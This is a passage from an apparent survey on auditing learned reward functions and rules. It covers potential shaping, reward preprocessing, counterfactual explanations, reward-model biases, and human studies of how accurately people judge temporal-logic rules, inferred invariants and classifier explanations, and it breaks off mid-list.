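The bonus that Xu and colleagues gave their robot for progress is an example of potential shaping, and there is a simple reason why it leaves the best policies unchanged. Shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along a run, the potential of each state in between appears twice: with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when it leaves. Discounting makes the two cancel exactly. If the potential is zero where the run ends, only the starting state's contribution remains:

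$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

No policy can choose where it starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

A small example shows how misleading the result can be. An agent starts at A and can reach the goal by a short route through B or a longer one through C and D. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The potentials are 5 for A, −10 for B, 10 for C and D, and 0 for the goal.

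| Step | Original reward | Change from shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 5 = −14 | −14 |
| B to goal | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 20 |
| A to C | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 4 |
| C to D | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| D to goal | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The rewards in the last column rank the two routes the same way as the original reward, though they will look badly wrong to an auditor who sees only that column. The first step of the short route has a reward of −14, the first step of the detour has a reward of 4, and reaching the goal from D has a reward of 0. With discounting, the short route's return is −14 + 0.9 × 20 = 4, and the detour's is 4 − 0.9 + 0 = 3.1. Under the original reward, the returns were 9 and 8.1. Both fell by 5, the potential of A, so the short route is still better by 0.9.

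When a reward model scores a whole answer at once, the episode has a single step, from the prompt to the end. Shaping can then only add the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt, and pairwise choices already leave that constant undetermined.

### Simplifying the reward before looking at it

A reward can look strange for harmless reasons. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) remove these harmless oddities before showing the reward to an auditor, by searching for the potential that makes the reward simplest. Their method only needs to query the reward network, so it works however the network was built.

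Jenner and Gleave try two definitions of "simplest". A sparse reward is close to zero on most steps, so the reader has to look at only a few. The method finds a sparse reward by minimising the average of $|r'|$ or of $\log(1+|r'|)$. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow a trend. They suggest showing people several versions, because no single formula captures what makes a reward readable.

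In the example above, the absolute rewards add up to 39 in the confusing version and 20 in the original. In the sparsest version, which is simpler than either, the potentials are 9 for A and C and 10 for B and D, and every step earns zero except the one from A to C, which earns −0.9. This version is equivalent to the original and very easy to read, but it shows only that the detour is bad, and the goal no longer appears in it. An auditor who wants to know what the agent is meant to do would learn more from the original.

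That happens here because the map has only one bad step. On a larger map, a version of this kind would need a penalty for every wasteful move. On Jenner and Gleave's 100-square grids, the search recovered something close to the original reward. They put a reward of 1 on a single square and disguised it with three different potentials, one of them random. After preprocessing, the square stood out again in each case. The method also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path.

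Rewards learned from simulated choices or demonstrations were harder to interpret. In the grids, those learned from choices remained very noisy, and those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill, preprocessing made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. The same method had removed all the noise from disguised versions of the true reward, so the remaining noise was probably error in what the networks had learned. Noise that no potential removes therefore deserves a closer look from an auditor.

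Allowing more kinds of changes would remove more of it. For instance, if the system will only run in one environment, the method could also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. But the modified reward might no longer be equivalent to the original if the system moved to an environment where those outcomes had different probabilities.

Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but training may not find it. Shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version the auditor approved.

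### Comparing two runs from the same starting point

Making test inputs by hand is slow, and people test only what they think of. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) generates test inputs automatically. Each explanation shows two short runs that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward of each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

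The method scores possible pairs on six criteria and picks the pair with the best weighted total:

- The two rewards should differ a lot.
- The runs should otherwise be similar.
- The pair should add something that earlier pairs did not show.
- The runs should diverge at a point where the agent's choice matters.
- The alternative should be something a trained agent might do, which the method judges by how much more reward it earns than the original.
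- Both runs should be short.

Wehner and colleagues tested this on a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert runs. They then generated explanations in three ways: with a tree search, with a simpler method that deviates from the original run for a few steps and then follows the trained policy, and at random.

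The main measure used a neural network in place of a human reader. The network received 46 hand-written features of each run, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards of new runs. The tree search produced the most useful explanations, at about 15 seconds each, but even with these the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, or about 36% of the variation. The reward function may explain some of the shortfall, since it often gave different rewards in apparently similar situations.

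A large difference in reward mattered most for the network's learning, while keeping the runs short hardly helped or even hurt. Wehner and colleagues say that this may not apply to people, who can consider only a few features at a time. A person also wouldn't study 800 pairs. The results show that the explanations contain usable information about the reward function, but not that a person could extract it.

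The choice of runs also limits what an auditor can find. The original runs come from an agent trained on the learned reward, and the tree search discards actions that this agent would almost never take. If no run came near the goal-removing object in the earlier example, it would not appear in any explanation.

### What people understood

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an early study with people, tested how well 124 participants without AI training understood an agent after watching it play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split the agent's predicted reward into types, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. People who saw both scored significantly better than those who saw neither, and each kind of explanation seemed to contribute. However, these explanations concerned the agent's predictions during play, not a reward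 function that someone had to approve.

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah argue that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where it has misunderstood them. They reported results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compares a broad range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features.

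Giving people the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity. But complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload, and people understood less when the reward had more features. The best alternative was an abstraction, which groups related features and describes each group. For complex rewards, abstractions were associated with a lower workload, and participants preferred them.

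Understanding a reward function can mean knowing which features matter and how much, or knowing what the function implies about how to act. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how well a person's reward function matches an agent's and found that they reflect these two underlying abilities.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measure both. They gave each square in a five-by-five grid a reward between −1 and 1 and showed participants a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. A program chose the groups by maximising

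$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z),$$

where $X$ is the square, $Y$ its reward and $Z$ its group. The first term is how much the group reveals about the reward, in bits, and the second is how much it reveals about the exact square, which measures the map's complexity. Two equal groups take one bit and four take two. A larger $\beta$ gives a coarser map.

They also measured distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts a square's reward from its group. If squares worth 0.2 and 0.6 share a group, the best guess for both is 0.4, and the squared error for each is 0.04. To vary distortion separately from complexity, they included some bad maps, such as vertical strips unrelated to the reward.

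After seeing a map, participants ranked squares by value and drew the best route they could. The first score is the number of pairwise comparisons that appear in both the true ranking and the participant's, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, two comparisons match out of four different ones, so the score is 0.5. The route score is

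$$1-\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{person}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

If the best route earns 3, the worst earns −1 and the participant's earns 2, the score is 0.75. Participants also answered six standard questions about workload.

The analysis included 45 of the 51 people who took part in the grid experiment, and 45 of the 47 who took part in a similar one with rewards for colours. Each person saw one reward function that varied smoothly and one that did not. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores always fall as distortion rises.

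| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Route score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly varying | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smoothly varying | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, with jumps | −0.40 | not significant | positive, not significant |

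The ranking results look almost too good, and the scoring may explain part of this. A person who ranks all the squares at random, without ties, should score about a third on average. But the line fitted to the grid data predicts a score of only 0.35 for a map with no distortion and lower scores for all others. Many participants must therefore have left squares tied or unranked, probably because coarse maps didn't let them tell squares apart. If so, the score partly measures how much detail each map shows, regardless of who reads it.

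The route scores avoid this problem, and they were nearly perfect for an undistorted grid map. With colours, however, they did not reliably fall as distortion rose. Sanneman and colleagues think this was because the pictures were more complex.

In these experiments, the reward function was correct by definition. Participants had to understand and use it, but they were not asked whether it was what anyone wanted.

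### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor who can't test every situation can sometimes test every input of one small kind. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten public reward models for language models. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bit of computer code. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3.

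Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. The bottom of the Gemma model's ranking was mostly slurs and words for violence, while the bottom of the Llama model's was mostly fragments of code. Both models also ranked words for minority groups at the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur unusually often in rejected answers in the training data, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalize mentions of those groups along with the abuse.

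Asking for the worst thing didn't simply reverse the ranking of tokens. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although being common doesn't make an answer better.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick between pairs of things from Wikipedia, covering more than 7,000 items. On average, a reward model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, where chance would be 50%. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. One model ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, but neither easily explains a gap that large.

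The method is exhaustive, but only for one-word answers to a few questions. Reward models learn mainly from longer answers, so many of these scores are extrapolations, like the grid network's output when there was no goal. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how such scores affect a language model in training. They also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score, but many of the answers they found were ungrammatical strings that a trained language model would be unlikely to write.

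### The same choices, different values

Two models from the same developer disagreed about love and freedom. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference to the language models that the developer had started from. They used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the preference is real.

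The original language models differed in the same way before any reward training. To find the words on which they differed most, the researchers computed

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that two language models give to the same answer. The first factor keeps out answers that neither would give. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the result is about 0.44. If they are one in a million and one in ten thousand, the ratio is much larger, but the result is only about 0.0002. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, "Freedom" came out at Llama's end of the list, and "Love" came second from the other end, behind a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

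The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same human comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It remained with about 77,000 comparisons and mostly went away with roughly 100,000 or more, although a model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. A public pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a clear gap, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model.

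A description of the preference data can't reveal such a difference, because the data were identical. An auditor who has read every comparison still needs to test the reward model itself, and to test it again if the developer changes the language model it is built on.

### Testing suspected biases in longer answers

For ordinary answers, researchers mostly look for one suspected bias at a time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several biases in five strong reward models. They found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on whether the writing resembled a particular language model's style.

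Measurements like these require someone to suspect the bias first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this step by generating possible reasons for a reward model's scores and filtering them with counterfactual tests. Michaud and colleagues similarly used maps to form a guess and hand-made grids to check it. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, *RewardExplainer* found six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

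The first two are easy to call faults, but whether the third is one depends on the answer. Many readers prefer "about 70% likely" to "probably", so a higher score is wrong only if nothing supports the number. A test that only adds a number to a sentence can't show whether anything supports it.

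## How accurately people judge the rules they are shown

Automated tests can flag a preference, but a person has to decide whether it is a fault. Researchers have rarely measured how often people get such decisions right. Siu and colleagues searched for work on temporal logic published from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret the formulas. Three cited research on human understanding to support the claim, and none had anyone but the authors try to interpret the formulas.

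### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test themselves. In their game, blue agents on a grid have to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Each question showed a starting position and a rule in signal temporal logic, which puts numbers on times and distances, as in "reach the flag within 20 steps". Blue may follow any plan that obeys the rule. Participants chose between three answers:

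- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plans that obey it lose.

The 62 participants were members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and checks systems mathematically. They practised with feedback, then judged 30 rules each and earned money for every correct answer. On average, they got 13.6 right, or 45%.

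Random guessing would have scored 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as decision trees and some as English text, with one condition per line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. They said they preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

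Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A manager therefore can't find the bad approvals by asking auditors which ones they feel unsure about.

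### One good path is not enough

Participants made most of their errors on rules that allowed blue to lose, which they misjudged more often than not. They usually judged valid rules correctly. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

Suppose a rule requires a robot to stay at least two squares away from red for the first 20 steps and to reach the goal within 30. The rule allows a path that runs into red at step 25, and one losing path is enough to reject a rule. People can easily picture a path that follows the rule and wins, but that shows only that the rule allows one good outcome.

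Auditors of learned constraints can make the same mistake. ILCL's faulty formula for visiting red, green and blue in that order accepts the intended route, so an auditor who checks only that route will approve it.

Overall accuracy can hide this tendency to approve. If 95 of 100 rules are right, an auditor who approves all of them unread is 95% accurate but misses all five wrong ones. A useful study therefore reports both the share of wrong rules that people keep and the share of right rules that they reject.

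### Asking people to show their work

One possible remedy is to make people draw examples before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with a similar game, in which a single agent must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. This time there were only two answers, valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

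Each participant judged ten rules. One group only read the rules. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths before they could call a rule valid, or one losing path before they could call it invalid. The paths were supposed to obey the rule, but a program checked this for only one of the two groups.

| Group | People analysed | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
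| Drew paths | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths that a program checked | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Fifty-five people completed the experiment. The table leaves out four who thought aloud while they worked and eight who, by the researchers' criteria, had given up. Overall accuracy was 65%. The differences between the groups were not significant, but with so few people, a useful effect is still possible. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the effect of drawing checked paths between a 6-point loss and a 16-point gain in accuracy. But drawing the paths took twice as long, and Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most real uses.

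The paths people drew show where their reasoning went wrong. In the group without a checker, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. People whose paths obeyed the rule were more likely to answer correctly when the rule was valid, but more likely to answer wrongly when it was invalid. In the invalid cases, they had found winning paths that the rule allowed and taken them as proof that it allowed no losing ones. Some people who correctly rejected a rule had based their answer on a losing path that the rule forbids.

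One participant had a better method and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, then checked whether the rule would stop it. If it would, the only way to lose was to run out of time.

In this experiment, people did not do significantly worse on invalid rules than on valid ones. Perhaps having to draw three paths to approve a rule but only one to reject it discouraged people from approving too easily, although those who only read the rules had no such incentive. Siu and colleagues did find a tendency to approve when they reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. People were generally better at recognising runs that satisfied the formula than runs that didn't.

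It would be wrong to conclude that people improved from 45% to 65% between the two game studies. With three answers, a participant who sensed that a rule was bad but gave the wrong reason scored nothing. With two answers, the same judgment counted as correct. One way to allow for guessing is to compute

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. This gives 0.18 for the capture-the-flag study and 0.30 for the study with drawings. Even these figures aren't properly comparable, because the people, games and rules were different, and only Hurley and colleagues removed participants who had given up.

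### Misreading the operators

People sometimes misjudge a rule because they misread its formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research behind *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake explaining temporal logic in a talk and the audience missed it. They tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had encountered temporal logic before, many of whom worked in formal methods.

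| Group | Errors when turning formulas into English | Errors when turning English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

An auditor mostly reads formulas, so the lower error rates are the relevant ones. Those rates are probably too high for ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that earlier students had gotten wrong.

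The most common reading mistake was thinking that "p until q" holds even if q never happens. About half of the 57 students made it, as did 9 of the 11 who thought aloud. Others believed that p has to stop as soon as q begins.

A missing "always" may be more dangerous. The formula "if red is on, then red is on three steps later" applies only to the first step of a run unless it begins with "always", but many people read it as a rule for every step. An auditor who makes the same mistake with "if a person is near, then the robot stops at the next step" will approve the formula, although it protects people only at the start of a run.

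People also assume that a conditional rule guarantees its condition will occur. One formula stated that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Similarly, a rule about what a robot must do after picking up a parcel doesn't require it to pick one up.

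People can read each part of a rule correctly without knowing what the whole rule allows. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students learning Z, another specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations only 63% of the time. This difficulty would also explain why English text did not help in capture the flag, since readers of a translated formula still have to think through the same set of plans.

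Training may reduce some of these errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor that adapts its exercises to each learner's misconceptions. Guided tools are another option. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used such a tool to ask questions in temporal logic about an agent's behaviour, and mostly understood the queries and the results.

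Some participants ignored the constraints on what the agent does between the start and the end of the behaviour. In one question, the start and end fitted every answer, so only the constraint could identify the right one. Other participants confused "behind" with "in front of", which would matter as much as a logical error in a rule for a car.

### A layout that helped

A change of structure seems to help more than a change of notation. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split long formulas into levels. One of their tasks is to put a circle in its place first, then a diamond and a star in any order, and finally a heart. The usual formula lists every pick-up and every placement, then adds conditions such as "don't pick up the diamond until the circle is in place". The hierarchical version defines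 each subtask separately, and its top line contains only the order:

$$\Diamond\big(\text{circle}\ \wedge\ \Diamond(\text{diamond and star}\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,\text{heart})\big).$$

Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a background in science or engineering and asked them to match each formula to one of four English descriptions, so guessing would score 25%. Each of the four tasks had a usual formula and a hierarchical one. Accuracy was 65.0% with the usual formulas and 86.3% with the hierarchical ones, and the average time per question fell from 78 to 47 seconds.

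These figures cover 20 people. The researchers excluded five others with low accuracy, reasoning that they did not understand temporal logic well enough, and this raised both scores. If those five had answered at random, including them would have lowered the scores to 57% and 74%. The gap would still be 17 points, so the exclusions probably don't explain the benefit, but they make it uncertain how well a typical reader would do.

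The paired formulas were also not equivalent, as Luo and Liu acknowledge. Under their definition, the hierarchical formula lets a robot that can carry several blocks pick up the diamond before it has placed the circle, as long as it doesn't finish the later subtask first. The usual formula forbids this, and a reader who sees "circle, then diamond and star" will probably assume that the hierarchical one does too. The test could not reveal this misunderstanding unless one of the four descriptions mentioned early pick-ups. It measured whether people recognised the intended task, but an auditor also needs to know what else the formula permits.

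Nearly three quarters of the answers to a separate set of questions favoured the hierarchical formulas. But people's preferences are a poor guide to how accurately they judge rules. In capture the flag, people preferred English text but did no better with it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people did better on questions about a team of agents when they used a new kind of summary, but they showed little preference for it, possibly because they were used to the old one's flowchart style.

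### Sorting rules that a program inferred

The closest match to an auditor's job comes from software testing. A tool called Daikon lists properties, called invariants, that held every time a program ran on test inputs. Like learned constraints, these are guesses from examples, and some are wrong because the tests never covered a case that breaks them.

Staats, Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), gave 30 students at two Korean universities the printed code of a small program and between 84 and 127 of its invariants. Students marked each invariant as correct or incorrect, or left it blank. Marking at random would give 50% accuracy. The researchers identified the incorrect invariants by running many random tests and then studying those that no test had broken.

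The students did not have to consider what anyone wanted. They could assume that the program was right and only had to check whether each invariant matched it. They still made many mistakes:

| Program | Students | Correct invariants rejected | Wrong invariants kept | Share wrong before sorting | Share wrong after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | graduate | 9.1% | 44.5% | 35% | 21% |
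| Matrix | graduate | 24.1% | 26.1% | 18% | 7% |
| Polynomial | graduate | 28.6% | 53.9% | 21% | 17% |
| Stack | undergraduate | 25.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 30% |
| Matrix | undergraduate | 31.0% | 39.9% | 20% | 13% |
| Polynomial | undergraduate | 31.7% | 45.3% | 17% | 12% |

The two error rates come from the average scores that Staats and colleagues report. Their introduction says that students rejected up to 39.8% of correct invariants, but the detailed results support 31.7%. Judging by the fractions behind the scores, a blank seems to count as an error, so the rates slightly overstate the errors of students who left some invariants unanswered. The last column applies these rates to each list to estimate the share of surviving invariants that would be wrong. For the undergraduates who sorted the stack's invariants, a session of up to 35 minutes would have reduced that share only from 35% to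 30%.

Staats and colleagues expected people to accept wrong invariants, but not to reject so many correct ones. They had assumed a person would either find a real counterexample or accept the invariant. Many students apparently thought they had found counterexamples that didn't exist.

Most people misjudged one invariant about a stack, which works like a pile of plates. The stack's `top` method returns the item on top, or the special value `null` if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that `top` returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty. This is false because a user can put `null` itself on the stack, and `top` then returns `null` although the stack isn't empty. The invariant still sounds right, and it presumably matches what the programmer had in mind.

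These cases all involve unusual behaviour that the reader doesn't expect, but most errors had no such clear explanation. The researchers found no correlation above 0.3 between errors and the length of the invariants, the operators in them, or the students' grades, years of programming or confidence. For most of the programs, the majority of invariants misled between 20% and 80% of the students. Removing one troublesome type of rule and leaving the rest to people would therefore not be enough.

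### Why an earlier study found it easy

Ten years earlier, Nimmer and Ernst had reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002). They asked 33 people to annotate three small programs until the tool ESC/Java could verify the programs. Some participants got help from Daikon. The researchers had deliberately given Daikon poor test inputs so that its suggestions would be imperfect. According to Staats and colleagues, Daikon made participants more likely to succeed on two of the three programs, and participants usually found it easy to remove wrong invariants.

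The results differ mainly because ESC/Java did much of the checking. If a suggested invariant was wrong, the tool usually reported it, and the participant could delete it. The students in Korea worked only on paper, without a tool to check their answers. The studies also measured different things. Nimmer and Ernst measured whether people completed the verification, which someone could do with the tool's help and still be bad at spotting mistakes without it. Staats and colleagues counted how many invariants people sorted correctly.

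A newer experiment follows the same pattern. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote annotations for short programs, half of them by hand and half with help from a language-model tool. The tool made them faster and considerably more successful. But each program came with tests that passed only if the annotations were correct, so the students always knew whether they had succeeded.

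ESC/Java can check an invariant against a program's code because the code determines whether the invariant is true. People who audit a learned constraint rarely have a similar check, because no code specifies what people want from a robot.

### Ratings, predictions and errors

Recent studies often measure something easier than error detection. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated generated program specifications from 1 to 5 on how much they helped in understanding the program and how well they captured its purpose. The ratings were good, and the students largely agreed about the purpose. But their agreement doesn't show that they were right, since the students who sorted the stack's invariants also mostly agreed on the wrong answer about the one with `null`.

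*ReShap* (2026) includes a more demanding test. People see a situation from a video game together with a readable version of the agent's policy, and predict what the agent will do. This tests whether they can follow the policy, which an auditor needs to do, but not whether they would notice that the policy is bad. In a separate task, participants watch clips of the original agent and of one that runs the readable policy, and rate how much they trust each.

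Seeing how a model works can help people predict its output but make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed people models that predicted apartment prices. The models made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and in whether people could see how they worked. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features. But when they could see a model's workings, they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

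Those participants saw a model's details and its prediction at the same time. An auditor can avoid this by writing down what a rule should do in a few important cases before reading it. Doing so seems likely to help, although none of these experiments tested it.

### What an audit leaves behind

How much an audit achieves depends on how often the auditor keeps wrong rules and how often they drop right ones. Suppose a program has learned 100 rules, of which 20 are wrong. If the auditor keeps 40% of the wrong rules and drops 20% of the right ones, roughly in line with the results for Daikon's invariants, 8 wrong rules and 64 right ones remain.

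| | Right rules | Wrong rules | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Dropped | 16 | 12 | 28 | |
| Kept | 64 | 8 | 72 | 11% |

The audit has nearly halved the error rate, at the price of 16 good rules. In general, if a share $b$ of the rules is wrong, and the auditor keeps a share $m$ of the wrong rules and drops a share $d$ of the right ones, the share of wrong rules among those that remain is

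$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m+(1-b)(1-d)}.$$

The audit reduces the error rate only if the auditor keeps wrong rules less often than right ones ($m < 1-d$). An auditor who keeps 80% of both kinds drops 20 rules and leaves the error rate at 20%.

An error rate of 11% is still high for a system that depends on several rules at once. If a robot uses ten of the 72 surviving rules, picked at random, the chance that all ten are right is about 28%, up from about 10% before the audit.

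A second auditor with the same error rates could help. If a rule is kept only when both approve it, and their mistakes are independent, about 51 of the 80 good rules and 3 wrong ones remain. The share of wrong rules among those kept falls to 6%, but about 29 good rules are lost. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since both auditors would probably approve the invariant about the empty stack. A second auditor who made exactly the same mistakes as the first would not change the result.

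Whether keeping a wrong rule is worse than dropping a right one depends on what the rules are for. In software testing, a wrong invariant causes false alarms, and a missing one lets some bugs through. If the rules ban dangerous actions, a wrong ban may only make a robot needlessly cautious, while each of the 16 dropped rules, which the 11% does not include, could leave it free to do something harmful.

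## Rules that look right and are wrong

Many people approve rules too readily or misread their operators, but a reader who avoids both mistakes can still approve a wrong rule. The text may describe something other than what the system runs. Several rules may fit the recordings, and the program may have picked the wrong one. The rule may hold only in the situations the data cover, or use a word in a sense the reader doesn't expect. Rereading the rule won't expose any of these faults, because finding each one requires a test on a case that reveals it.

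### A bail classifier with a clean explanation

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for these decisions and then tried to mislead people about how it worked. Their data had 37 features for each of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail. A defendant counted as "risky" if they had fled or committed a new crime after release.

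The researchers recruited 47 law students, 16 of whom said they knew the bail process in depth. The other 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. The students first marked which features a classifier should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use. The researchers then built a classifier that used the features the students had rejected and left out the ones they had chosen. One of its rules classed African American men who paid no rent as risky.

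The classifier was itself a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some of the 41 students in this stage and find out whether people would accept it if they knew how it worked. The others each saw one of three explanations, which were similar lists that imitated the classifier's predictions. All the students said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

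| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw the classifier itself. That ratio is imprecise because the groups were small. The percentages fit 1 of 11, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9 people (40 in total, one short of 41). If one more student who saw the classifier itself had trusted it, the ratio would have been about 5. But a gap between 8 of 9 and 1 of 11 is very unlikely to be chance. In their written reasons, the students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared in the list. The researchers had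 warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

An explanation with 98.2% fidelity can still be wrong about much of a particular group. Among 10,000 defendants, it gives the wrong prediction for 180. If all 180 belonged to a group of 1,000, the explanation would be wrong about 18% of that group. An auditor should ask for fidelity by group, including groups defined by features the explanation leaves out.

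### Perfect fidelity to a different rule

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove two theorems about when such explanations exist. The first is that an explanation can agree with a model on every case in the data and still conceal a feature that people would reject. The proof uses two features that always have the same value.

Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone born abroad and accepts everyone else. In the bank's records, the applicants born abroad are exactly those with a credit history shorter than two years. The rule "refuse if the credit history is shorter than two years" then matches the network on every applicant on file, and more tests on the same records can't reveal a difference.

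| Born abroad | Short credit history | In the records | Network | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refuses | refuses |
| no | no | yes | accepts | accepts |
| no | yes | no | accepts | refuses |
| yes | no | no | refuses | accepts |

The rules give different results only for the last two kinds of applicant, so the auditor has to invent one of these applicants and see what the network does. Michaud and colleagues did the same with their hand-made grids. This test requires access to the network and some suspicion of what credit history might be a proxy for.

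The second theorem covers features that coincide only roughly. It adds up three errors:

- how often the best readable explanation, with no features off limits, disagrees with the model
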